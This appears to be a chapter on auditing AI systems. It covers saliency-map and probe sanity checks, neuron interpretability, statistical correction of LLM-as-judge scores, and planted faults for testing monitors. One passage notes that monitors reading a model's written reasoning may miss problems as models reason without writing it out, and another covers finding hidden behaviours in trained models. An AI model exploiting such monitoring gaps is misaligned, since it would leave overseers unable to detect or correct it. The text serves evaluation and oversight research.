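Many audits need little more than a record of the system's decisions. An employer that wants to know whether its screener rejected women more often than men last year has all 10,000 decisions on file, and the weights would add very little. Such records are much weaker evidence of how a system will behave in new situations. A chatbot's ordinary conversations reveal little about what someone could extract from it by trying hundreds of phrasings, and a hospital's records can't show how a dosing system will handle a drug that nobody there has prescribed. Even a system that passes its audits consistently may do so because of a flawed rule, and may stop passing when the applicants change.

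The access an auditor needs depends on the question:

| Question | Access needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the screener reject women more often than men? | Outside access or past decisions | The answer is a rate, which the auditor can count |
| Can a determined user get dangerous instructions from a chatbot? | Inside access | A guided search finds failures that random queries would rarely hit |
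| Did the developer train the model on the test cases? | The developer's records | Memorised answers can look just like good ones |
| What would have changed the decision on applicant 4,812? | Outside access | The auditor can edit the résumé and run it again |
| What inside the network produced that decision? | Inside access and an explanation tool | The same decision could come from different computations |

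Outside access may also become less informative as models improve. A monitor that reads a model's outputs and written reasoning can't catch a problem that appears in neither. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why researchers at the AI developer Anthropic are worried about relying on this text. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

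### Saliency maps and the random-weight test

An auditor with inside access needs a tool to make sense of billions of numbers. That tool is also an evaluator, because its output can be wrong about the system. For example, a heatmap that marks the edge of a mole implies that the classifier relied on that edge, when it may not have. Researchers can still test how often a tool misleads, though Durán and Jongsma object that explanation tools only move the opacity elsewhere.

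The heatmaps in medical AI are usually saliency maps, which colour each part of an input by its effect on the output. In a model with the formula f = 3x₁ − 2x₂, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2. These sensitivities, 3 and −2, are the gradient, and they fully describe how this simple model's output depends on its inputs. For a photograph, the tool calculates the output's sensitivity to every pixel, but in a deep network these sensitivities hold only for small changes to that image.

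The raw maps tend to be noisy, so researchers have invented variants. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. Integrated gradients adds up the sensitivities as the image goes from a blank baseline to full strength, which helps when the effect of a pixel has already levelled off.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several of these tools by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. This erases what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change substantially. Maps from plain gradients did, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same on every network and dataset, however much of the network the researchers randomized.

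When the researchers applied integrated gradients to a photograph of a junco, a small bird, its outline remained visible in the map even after they had randomised several blocks of the model's layers. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were no longer related to the original ones. Anyone judging the maps by eye would have missed this. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using the model. A doctor might find a heatmap persuasive because it follows the outline of the mole, even though a broken classifier could produce the same outline.

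The second test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. The network did no better than guessing on new images, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, which looked plausible.

The random-weight test, a second-order evaluator, has faults of its own. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that its results depend on the images. The researchers built pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and produced maps visibly different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, therefore passed this one. One likely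 reason is that in a photograph with a single prominent object, a map that only traces outlines will highlight the same object as a map that reflects the model.

Passing a randomisation test is weaker evidence about a feature attribution tool than failing one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these tools, describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a tool can pass them and still be useless for the task at hand.

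Researchers still use the test, sometimes with better controls. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied it to models of the Earth's weather and climate, with Hurricane Laura as one of the cases. It compared integrated-gradients explanations from the trained model with those from five randomised versions, and compared the five with one another. The trained model's explanations always resembled the random ones less than the random ones resembled each other. The second comparison provided a baseline for deciding how low a correlation should count as a pass. Integrated gradients did well here but had doubtful results on the junco, so a hospital should ask whether anyone has tested its tool on the kind of images the hospital uses.

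### Probes and the dead salmon

Unlike a saliency map, which deals with the input, a probe is used to find information inside the network. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the screener detects applicants' sex from résumés that don't mention it. The auditor could run 1,000 résumés from applicants whose sex is known through the model, record the activity of one layer, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict each applicant's sex from that activity. If the probe does well on résumés it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about sex.

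A successful probe doesn't mean the screener uses the information. A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. It had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, as the auditor did with the 20 requirements.

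The paper then reports a similar test on BERT, a well-known language model, after giving it random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe could still predict to some extent whether a sentence was positive or negative. This result is easier to explain than the salmon result. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't destroy it, so different words still produce different numbers, and the probe can learn from them.

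The obvious control is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If training had made no difference, the probe would have a 1 in 21 chance, or 4.8%, of scoring higher on the trained network than on all of 20 random copies. When the researchers applied this kind of test to probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others became much weaker. The control takes little enough compute to use on large models, and an auditor who reports a probe's accuracy without it hasn't shown much.

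Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network, a harder problem that random copies don't solve. Suppose two neurons in the screener can each reject an applicant who lacks a licence. If an auditor switches off either one, the other still rejects the applicant, so an auditor who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that large networks are full of such redundancy, and recommends that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit instead of picking one.

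Similar doubts apply to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze important parts of these autoencoders at random values. The frozen versions did about as well as fully trained ones at isolating concepts such as sentiment, and at changing the model's behaviour when researchers edited the features. A good score on either test therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

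### When one model describes another

People can't inspect millions of neurons by hand, so researchers use automated interpretability. One AI model is given inputs that activate a neuron and writes a short description of them, such as "mentions of pets". A second model is given the description, but not the real activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to various inputs. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the description scores.

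This puts two more evaluators between the auditor and the network, plus a scoring formula that can be wrong in its own right. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with six images showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron responds only to the first three, so the right description is "pet". They score four descriptions in three ways:

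| Description | Share of activating images that fit it | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap between the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The first score is the same for "pet" and "animal", and the second is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only the overlap (the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one) is higher for "pet", the right answer, than for the other three. Yet the first score may be the most common way to evaluate such descriptions. Researchers show people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits, so a sufficiently vague description always passes.

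Oikarinen and colleagues used two general tests to check methods for scoring descriptions. One makes the correct description too narrow by randomly deleting half of its labels, and the other makes it too broad by adding extra ones. A sound scoring method should give a lower score in both cases. Only 5 of the 18 methods they tried passed both tests. One method that failed, which OpenAI's 2023 project on language models had used, scores a description on a mixture of the strongest inputs and random ones.

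High accuracy can still mislead when a neuron is rarely active. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron activates on 1 passage in 1,000. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick 4,995 others, so only about 2% of its picks would be right.

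Tigges and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which they changed the network and compared the effect with what the description predicted. They switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced its activity with values that the judge inferred from the description alone. If the description captured what the neuron does, the model should recover. It regained 73% of the performance that this method could have restored, at least where the neuron was strongly active. That is impressive for a short piece of text, though the description misses more than a quarter of the effect.

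Interventions can also mislead. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction in a model's internal activity that steered it towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he pushed along it. Testing only one strength would have suggested that the direction stood for one thing. He also found two directions that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third. Researchers who alter a component should therefore try several strengths and combinations before deciding what it does.

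### Whether single neurons are readable

Most researchers used to think that single neurons could not be usefully described. Anthropic (2023) gave the usual reason, that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The classic example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders became popular largely as a way to separate such mixtures.

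In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this view was mostly mistaken. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and started the 2023 OpenAI project that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, the essay estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

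On this account, many neurons that seem to detect a mixture of things have gradually extended their range. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

The jump from 1.7% to 90% is partly due to a change of measure. Cammarata says the figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single job. For example, a neuron that responds to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats could be counted as doing one job or two. The percentage is best read as a sign that neurons are much more orderly than people thought.

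Support came in November from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic. The paper examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description based on the neuron's inputs hadn't mentioned the name.

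They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This differs from Cammarata's claim, because a neuron that helped with cooking in one sentence and tax law in the next would pass their test without having one main job. The 1% figure is consistent with Cammarata's 90% but doesn't confirm it.

If neurons are readable, auditors may not need an autoencoder, and they would have one fewer evaluator to check. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as compactly as autoencoder features do.

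The main difficulty is the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results don't refute Cammarata's 90%, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

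It does limit how useful the 90% is to an auditor. Reading 286,000 descriptions at one per second would take 79 hours, and that covers only one token of one résumé. If 3% of the neurons remained unexplained, the account would have more than 8,000 gaps. Software could read and summarise the descriptions, but then somebody would have to check the summary.

Readable neurons are more useful for narrower jobs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, but now gives more attention to the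 narrower tasks of catching unwanted behaviour and tracing its causes.

### Using a simple model instead

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed that organisations making high-stakes decisions use models that people can read, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She argued that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, since an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. She also disputed that readable models have to be less accurate, especially when the data consists of meaningful variables such as age and number of previous offences. One of her examples is a list of three or four rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

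A readable model needs no explanation tool, so nobody has to check one. The model can still be wrong, but people can see how. If the model that rated asthmatic pneumonia patients as low-risk had been a short list of rules, a doctor could have spotted the rule about asthma and removed it.

The drawbacks of requiring a readable model depend on the task. Mammograms are images rather than tables of data, and a hospital that insisted on readable rules would have to find some that match what radiologists achieved with an opaque system in the Swedish trial. Building a good readable model also takes time from people who know the field, and vendors have little reason to pay for it, because customers could copy a formula they can read. Job applicants could also learn the formula and tailor their résumés to it.

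Résumés fall in between. A simple points system could add up years of experience, licences and skills, but with 10,000 applications, a language model would probably have to extract these from the text. The system would still be partly opaque, but the opaque part would answer questions like "does this person have three years of backend work?", which a recruiter can check against the résumé, instead of "is this a good candidate?", which often has no agreed answer.

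The employer may still prefer the opaque screener because it seems more accurate. If it were right 95% of the time and the points system 93%, switching to the points system would mean 200 more mistakes in 10,000 decisions. But checking 200 decisions from each system couldn't reliably detect a gap that small. An employer should confirm that the opaque screener is more accurate before giving up a readable model for it.

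## Measuring an automated judge against known answers

An automated judge could grade all 10,000 of the screener's decisions in an afternoon, but the grades are only useful to someone who knows how often the judge accepts incorrect outputs and how often it rejects correct ones. The judge's sensitivity (q1) is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its specificity (q0) is the share of incorrect outputs it rejects. A judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and gives every system a perfect score.

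### Correcting the pass rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to measure both numbers and use them to correct a judge's score. The correction dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen devised it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs that the judge will grade.
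2. Have people establish the right answer for each one, without seeing the judge's grades.
3. Run the judge on the same sample and count how many of the correct outputs it accepts (this gives q1) and how many of the incorrect ones it rejects (q0).
4. Run the judge on all the outputs, note the raw pass rate p, and correct it.
5. Report the corrected rate with an interval that includes the uncertainty in q1 and q0 as well as in p.

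The correction follows from counting what the judge accepts. Let θ be the true share of correct outputs. The judge accepts a share q1 of those, and wrongly accepts a share 1 − q0 of the rest, so

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = θ(q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

If q0 + q1 is 1, the judge accepts correct and incorrect outputs equally often. Its grades then contain no information about correctness, and the formula divides by zero.

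Say the screener writes a reason for each of its 9,500 rejections, and the employer wants to know how many of the reasons are accurate. The judge accepts 3,800 of them, so p = 0.40. Recruiters check a random sample of 200 against the résumés and find 60 accurate and 140 inaccurate. The judge accepted 54 of the 60 (q1 = 0.90) and rejected 112 of the 140 (q0 = 0.80). The corrected rate is 0.20/0.70, or 28.6%, and more than a third of the reasons the judge accepted were inaccurate.

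Suppose that the judge's specificity is really 0.70, and that it did well on the sample by luck. The true rate is then 0.10/0.60, or 16.7%. A ten-point error in measuring the judge has caused a twelve-point error in the screener's estimated rate, even though the screener and its grades haven't changed. This kind of luck isn't rare in small samples. If the recruiters had found only 20 inaccurate reasons, a judge with a specificity of 0.70 would have had nearly a one-in-four chance of rejecting at least 16 of them, and so appearing to have a specificity of 0.80 or better.

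### How wide the interval should be

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here n is the number of outputs the judge graded, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs in the labelled sample. Grading more outputs with the judge shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only when people label more outputs. The denominator makes everything worse for a poor judge, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error above it. (For small samples, they also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind q1 and q0.)

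In the employer's case the first term is tiny, and almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. The table gives 95% intervals for four ways of using the same data:

| Method | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct p, treating q1 and q0 as exact | 28.6% | 27% to 30% |
| Correct p, including the uncertainty in q1 and q0 | 28.6% | 21% to 36% |
| Ignore the judge and use the 200 labels alone | 30.0% | 24% to 36% |
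| Use the judge to adjust the estimate from the labels | 29.4% | 25% to 34% |

The first interval is far too narrow. The second reflects the actual uncertainty, but it is wider than the third, so the employer would have done better not to use the judge's 9,500 grades.

The last method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the 30% that the recruiters found. The judge accepted 41% of the sample but 40% of all the reasons, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average, so the method lowers the estimate a little. The size of the reduction depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the recruiters'. With a fresh random sample, this method usually makes better use of the labels than the 1978 formula.

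The formula is more useful when the labels come from somewhere else. For example, an employer might reuse last year's labels even though the screener now gets more reasons right. Lee and colleagues show that methods like prediction-powered inference can become biased in this situation, while the formula still works if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output is correct. That strict condition often fails.

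High pass rates cause a different problem. The corrected figure then depends heavily on the judge's specificity, which is hard to measure because mistakes are rare. The employer's judge marked 96% of the screener's 10,000 decisions as right. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.99 and its specificity is 0.50, 93.9% of the decisions were actually right, which means 612 mistakes rather than 400. If its specificity is only 0.20, 84.2% were right, which means 1,579 mistakes. With 612 mistakes in total, a random sample of 200 decisions would contain about 12. A judge that catches half of all mistakes could easily catch anywhere from 3 to 9 of those 12, and the corrected figure would then fall anywhere between 87.5% and 96%.

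Extra examples of mistakes have to come from a source that doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts. Searching the decisions that the judge rejected would make it look better than it is, because every mistake found that way is one that the judge caught. If the evaluator has an independent source, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, and using the results to decide how many more of each to collect.

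### When the judge's instructions change

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the judge's prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, mark another model's answers to questions about videos. They changed the four worked examples in the judge's prompt while keeping the answers the same, and compared the judge's marks with human ones on 200 answers, of which people accepted 113.

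With two examples that ended in acceptance and two in rejection, the judge wrongly accepted 40 answers and wrongly rejected 42. With three acceptances and one rejection, it wrongly accepted 66 and wrongly rejected 7. Its sensitivity rose from 63% to 94%, its specificity fell from 54% to 24%, and the pass rate rose from 55.5% to 86%. Using three rejections and one acceptance did not lower the pass rate by a similar amount. The set with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types, which might explain some of the increase, but a separate test with one example at a time showed a shift in the same direction.

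The balanced prompt may be the more misleading of the two. With it, the judge passed 55.5% of answers, close to the human figure of 56.5%, but only because its two kinds of mistake happened to cancel out. It was wrong about 82 of the 200 answers. If the system improved to 80% correct and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the pass rate would rise by only four points. Someone who had checked the judge by comparing averages would conclude that the system had barely improved.

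An employer therefore needs to measure the judge again whenever it edits the judge's prompt or its vendor replaces the underlying model.

### Comparing two systems

Organisations often want to know which of two systems is better, and a judge that can score one system well enough may not be accurate enough to compare two. People tend to describe a judge by how often it agrees with experts, but *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows how little that rate guarantees. A judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can score one system ten points too high and another ten points too low. Only a measured gap of more than 20 points therefore guarantees that the higher-scoring system is better, and the best models often differ by two or three points.

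They also prove that a judge can rank systems in exactly the wrong order. For example, a judge might itself be able to answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and system B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks an answer as correct when it matches its own, so it accepts the 80 correct answers and any mistakes it shares with a system. It shares all 15 of system A's mistakes and all 5 of system B's, so it gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85. Their true scores are 85 for A and 95 for B.

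Real systems are rarely nested this neatly, but the top of a ranking can still be badly wrong. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B, which scored 79% on the large multiple-choice test MMLU, to grade ten leading models on the same test. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one.

Correcting the scores helps only if the correction is right for both systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied the shortcut of measuring the judge once and applying the same q1 and q0 to every system. Fiedler summarises a judge by J = q0 + q1 − 1, the denominator of the correction. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

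The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions but 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers to the same questions, which is low enough that the judge may have been guessing. A second judge had the same trouble with Gemma 3's biology answers. Both judges were more consistent on maths. In one of the two subjects, the shared correction ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence.

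The last section compared an opaque screener with a readable points system. Suppose the points system is right 95% of the time and the screener 93%. The judge accepts 95% of correct decisions from either. It rejects 80% of the points system's mistakes but only 30% of the screener's, because the judge and the screener are both language models and misread résumés in similar ways. The raw pass rates are 91.3% for the points system and 93.3% for the screener, so the less accurate system scores higher. If the employer measured the judge's error rates on the points system's decisions and used the same correction for both, it would estimate accuracies of 95.0% for the points system and 97.7% for the screener. The correction would widen the screener's false lead from 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points.

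Fiedler recommends measuring J separately on each system and reporting the difference. If the difference is clearly not zero, the two systems should not share a correction. A difference close to zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, since the sample may be too small to detect a real difference. Measuring each system separately takes much of the work that sharing a correction would save, but an evaluator who has established that a judge treats certain systems alike can reuse the measurement later.

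The employer has an easier option, because each decision is either shortlist or reject. When both systems make the same decision about an applicant, they are both right or both wrong, so that applicant doesn't affect the gap in accuracy between them. If they disagree about 800 of the 10,000 applicants, recruiters need to review only those 800. A two-point gap means one system is right on 500 of them and the other on 300. A random sample of 200 disagreements would be enough to detect this reliably, and recruiters could review it in ten hours without an automated judge. This doesn't work for open-ended outputs such as summaries, where two different answers can both be good.

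### What comparisons cannot reveal

For open-ended outputs, evaluators often show the judge two answers and ask which is better. Many judges favor long or well-formatted answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2026) shows that even with a large number of comparisons, evaluators cannot estimate this bias and subtract it without more information.

They use a standard model of comparisons, in which the chance that the judge prefers answer a to answer b depends on

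(θa − θb) + c(xa − xb) + κ

The θs are the true qualities of the two answers, and x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. c is how much the judge favors elaborate answers, and κ is how much it favors whichever answer comes first.

Suppose a judge has a taste for elaboration of c = 2, which adds 2 points to the apparent quality of any elaborate answer. An elaborate answer of quality 1 then has an apparent quality of 3 and beats a terse answer of quality 2 by one point, which in this model means that the judge prefers it 73% of the time (ignoring any effect of order). The model predicts the same 73% if the elaborate answer really has a quality of 3 and the judge has no taste for elaboration. For any set of answers, adding some amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting the same amount from c leaves all the predicted results unchanged. So no number of comparisons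 can distinguish a biased judge from a fair one that has seen better elaborate answers. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons brought them no closer to separating the two.

Order is different. An evaluator can show the judge the same two answers both ways round, so κ can be estimated from comparisons alone.

Programs that claim to remove a judge's preference for elaborate answers base their numbers on an assumption, usually that such answers are no better on average than terse ones. The correction helps when that is roughly true, but does harm once quality and elaboration are correlated strongly enough. In tests, the correlation at which it began to do harm ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up. In many real tasks, a longer answer is longer because it contains more, so the correction would penalise good work.

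One solution is to label some answers by hand and see whether the correction brings the judge closer to the labels. With at least ten labelled answers, this check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 simulated decisions, although the true rate could still be as high as 6%. The other solution is to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, so that any consistent preference must be about style.

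Whether it is worth correcting for a bias toward elaborate answers depends on the judge. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate one every time. Among the 15 judges tested, the bias was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. The correction raised the share of the five best answers that Llama-3.1-8B identified from 50% to 82%, but lowered it from 86% to 79% for a simulated judge with no bias.

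### How many labels a judge can save

Every method that works needs some labels, but a judge can reduce how many. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, its grades can at best halve the number of labels needed for a given precision, however many outputs it grades.

Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. The first part of the proof shows that adding the judge's grades makes n labels worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) labels. Roughly, ρ² is the share of the variation in the true grades that the judge accounts for, and people still have to measure the rest. The second part shows that ρ² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the system is right. At least half the variation is then left over, so the evaluator needs at least half as many labels as it would without the judge.

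Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right, and a judge is also right 90% of the time. If the judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong outputs and 90 of the 900 right ones, only half of its rejections are correct. Here ρ² is 0.39, and 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as about 328 labels alone. Even a judge that caught all 100 mistakes would, at the same overall accuracy, wrongly reject 100 good outputs, and the 200 labels would be as informative as 360.

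The theorem assumes that the judge marks each output as simply right or wrong, although a slightly weaker version of the theorem covers judges that give scores on a scale. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, and that the method of combining grades and labels is unbiased and doesn't use the content of the outputs to predict where the judge will go wrong. Most importantly, it assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. If the judge can run a program and see whether it works, it may be far more accurate than the model that wrote the program, and the limit doesn't apply.

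The limit therefore matters most to developers testing their newest model, for which no better judge exists. An employer that uses a leading model to grade an older, cheaper screener may save more labels, but this isn't guaranteed. The screener's reasons were right only about 29% of the time and the judge grading them was right about 83% of the time, yet its grades made 200 labels worth only about 340. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues saved more than half the labels only when top models judged much weaker ones.

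Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, avoid one of the assumptions by accepting a little bias in return for fewer large errors when labels are scarce. They use the labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, and keep the estimate within it. A version that also sorts outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, which is roughly what 40% more labels would achieve.

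Automated judges can be just as disappointing when they are used to decide whether a system is safe enough to use. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) presume that a system's failure rate is above the limit until the evidence shows otherwise. Their test converts the limit into the share of outputs that the judge would reject from a system exactly at the limit. If the limit is 10% and the judge rejects 90% of failures and 5% of good outputs, that share is 13.5%. To pass, the system's rejection rate must be below that share by a margin that allows for chance and for errors in measuring the judge.

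Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 judge grades and 200 labels, 20 of them failures. By this formula, the system passes only if its corrected failure rate is below about 6.8%. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be about 9.3%. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap. With the 200 labels alone, the threshold would be about 6.5%, so the 10,000 judge grades barely help. Feng and colleagues also work out when a judge helps, and advise checking this before relying on one.

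All these results are about estimating a rate, but a mediocre judge can be very useful for finding individual mistakes. In the example with 1,000 outputs, someone who reviewed only the 180 that the judge rejected would find 90 of the 100 mistakes.

### When experts disagree

So far, this section has treated the labels as true. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have some rule for settling their disagreements. In the study of video answers, the two human markers disagreed on 30 of the 200 answers in one dataset. Ahmad and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.7 decide those cases, so one AI model helped create the ground truth for measuring another.

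An automated judge of AI safety research proposals is harder to check, because no answer key exists and researchers disagree about most proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, barely above chance, so a test built on those scores would have measured very little.

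Baig and colleagues credit two steps with making the labels usable. Researchers discussed their disagreements with a partner and then revised their scores, and they kept only judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about. Together these steps raised agreement with researchers outside the discussion to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92. They estimate that other experienced researchers would match the label on 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it on 60%, and no other model was clearly better than chance.

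With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from luck.

The human figure of 77% is how often two researchers agree, not how often researchers are right, because each label comes from a single researcher. If every pair has a right answer, and researchers are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, they would need to be right about 87% of the time to agree that often. A model that always chose the better proposal would then score only about 87%, because about 13% of the labels would be wrong. The correction formula also applies here, with the researchers as the imperfect judge. Setting q1 and q0 to 0.87 raises Fable 5's 60% to about 64%. But researchers in the same field probably share some of their mistakes. If so, they agree more often than their accuracy would predict,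 and no formula can recover the truth from their labels alone.

The filtering also limits the result to proposals that at least one researcher felt sure about, and a research group probably needs the least help with those. On closer calls, there may be no agreed answer for a model to match.

Another option is to wait until the experiments are done and score a model on how well it predicted their results. This is a different skill from matching experts. A laboratory should test how well a model matches experts if it wants the model to stand in for its researchers' feedback, and how well it predicts results if it wants to know which experiments to run, at least where the results arrive soon enough to use.

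## Testing evaluators with planted faults

A planted fault is a defect that someone inserts on purpose to see whether an evaluator finds it. Because the tester chose the defect, they know the right answer even when experts disagree and outcomes arrive late or never. Castleman and colleagues tested screeners in a similar way by removing a qualification from a résumé, and a tester can check saliency maps the same way by replacing the network's weights with random numbers.

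### Paying a monitor to find violations

Planted faults can also give a monitor a reason to look, as the economist David Rahman showed in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). Suppose an employer pays a recruiter to verify applicants' licences, and pays an inspector to check that the recruiter does so. Each inspection takes effort that the inspector values at $10. If the recruiter is diligent, the inspector can skip the inspections, report that everything is fine and be right every time, so the employer can't tell this inspector from an honest one.

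Rahman's solution is for the employer to create some violations. For example, the employer might secretly tell the recruiter to skip the check in one case in ten. The inspector earns a $200 bonus for reporting one of these skipped checks, but pays a $50 fine for reporting a skipped check in a case where the employer had told the recruiter to do the check.

| What the inspector does | Planted violation (1 in 10) | No violation (9 in 10) | Average |
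|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects and reports truthfully | $190 | −$10 | $10 |
| Reports that all is well without looking | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Reports a violation without looking | $200 | −$50 | −$25 |

Honest inspection now pays best. If c is the cost of an inspection and μ is the share of cases with a planted violation, the bonus has to exceed c/μ, or the inspector earns more by not looking. The fine has to exceed c/(1 − μ), or the inspector earns more by reporting violations without looking. In this example, the bonus has to exceed $100 and the fine about $11. Planting fewer violations disrupts the work less but requires a bigger bonus. If only one case in 1,000 had a planted violation, the bonus would have to exceed $10,000.

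An inspector who finds a skipped check can't tell whether the employer planted it, so the inspector has a reason to report genuine violations too. But an employer that doesn't investigate reports will fine the inspector for reporting a genuine violation. With these payments, and after subtracting the cost of inspecting, honest inspection pays better than not looking only while genuine violations are less than twice as common as planted ones. This incentive also fails if the recruiter tells the inspector which cases to look at.

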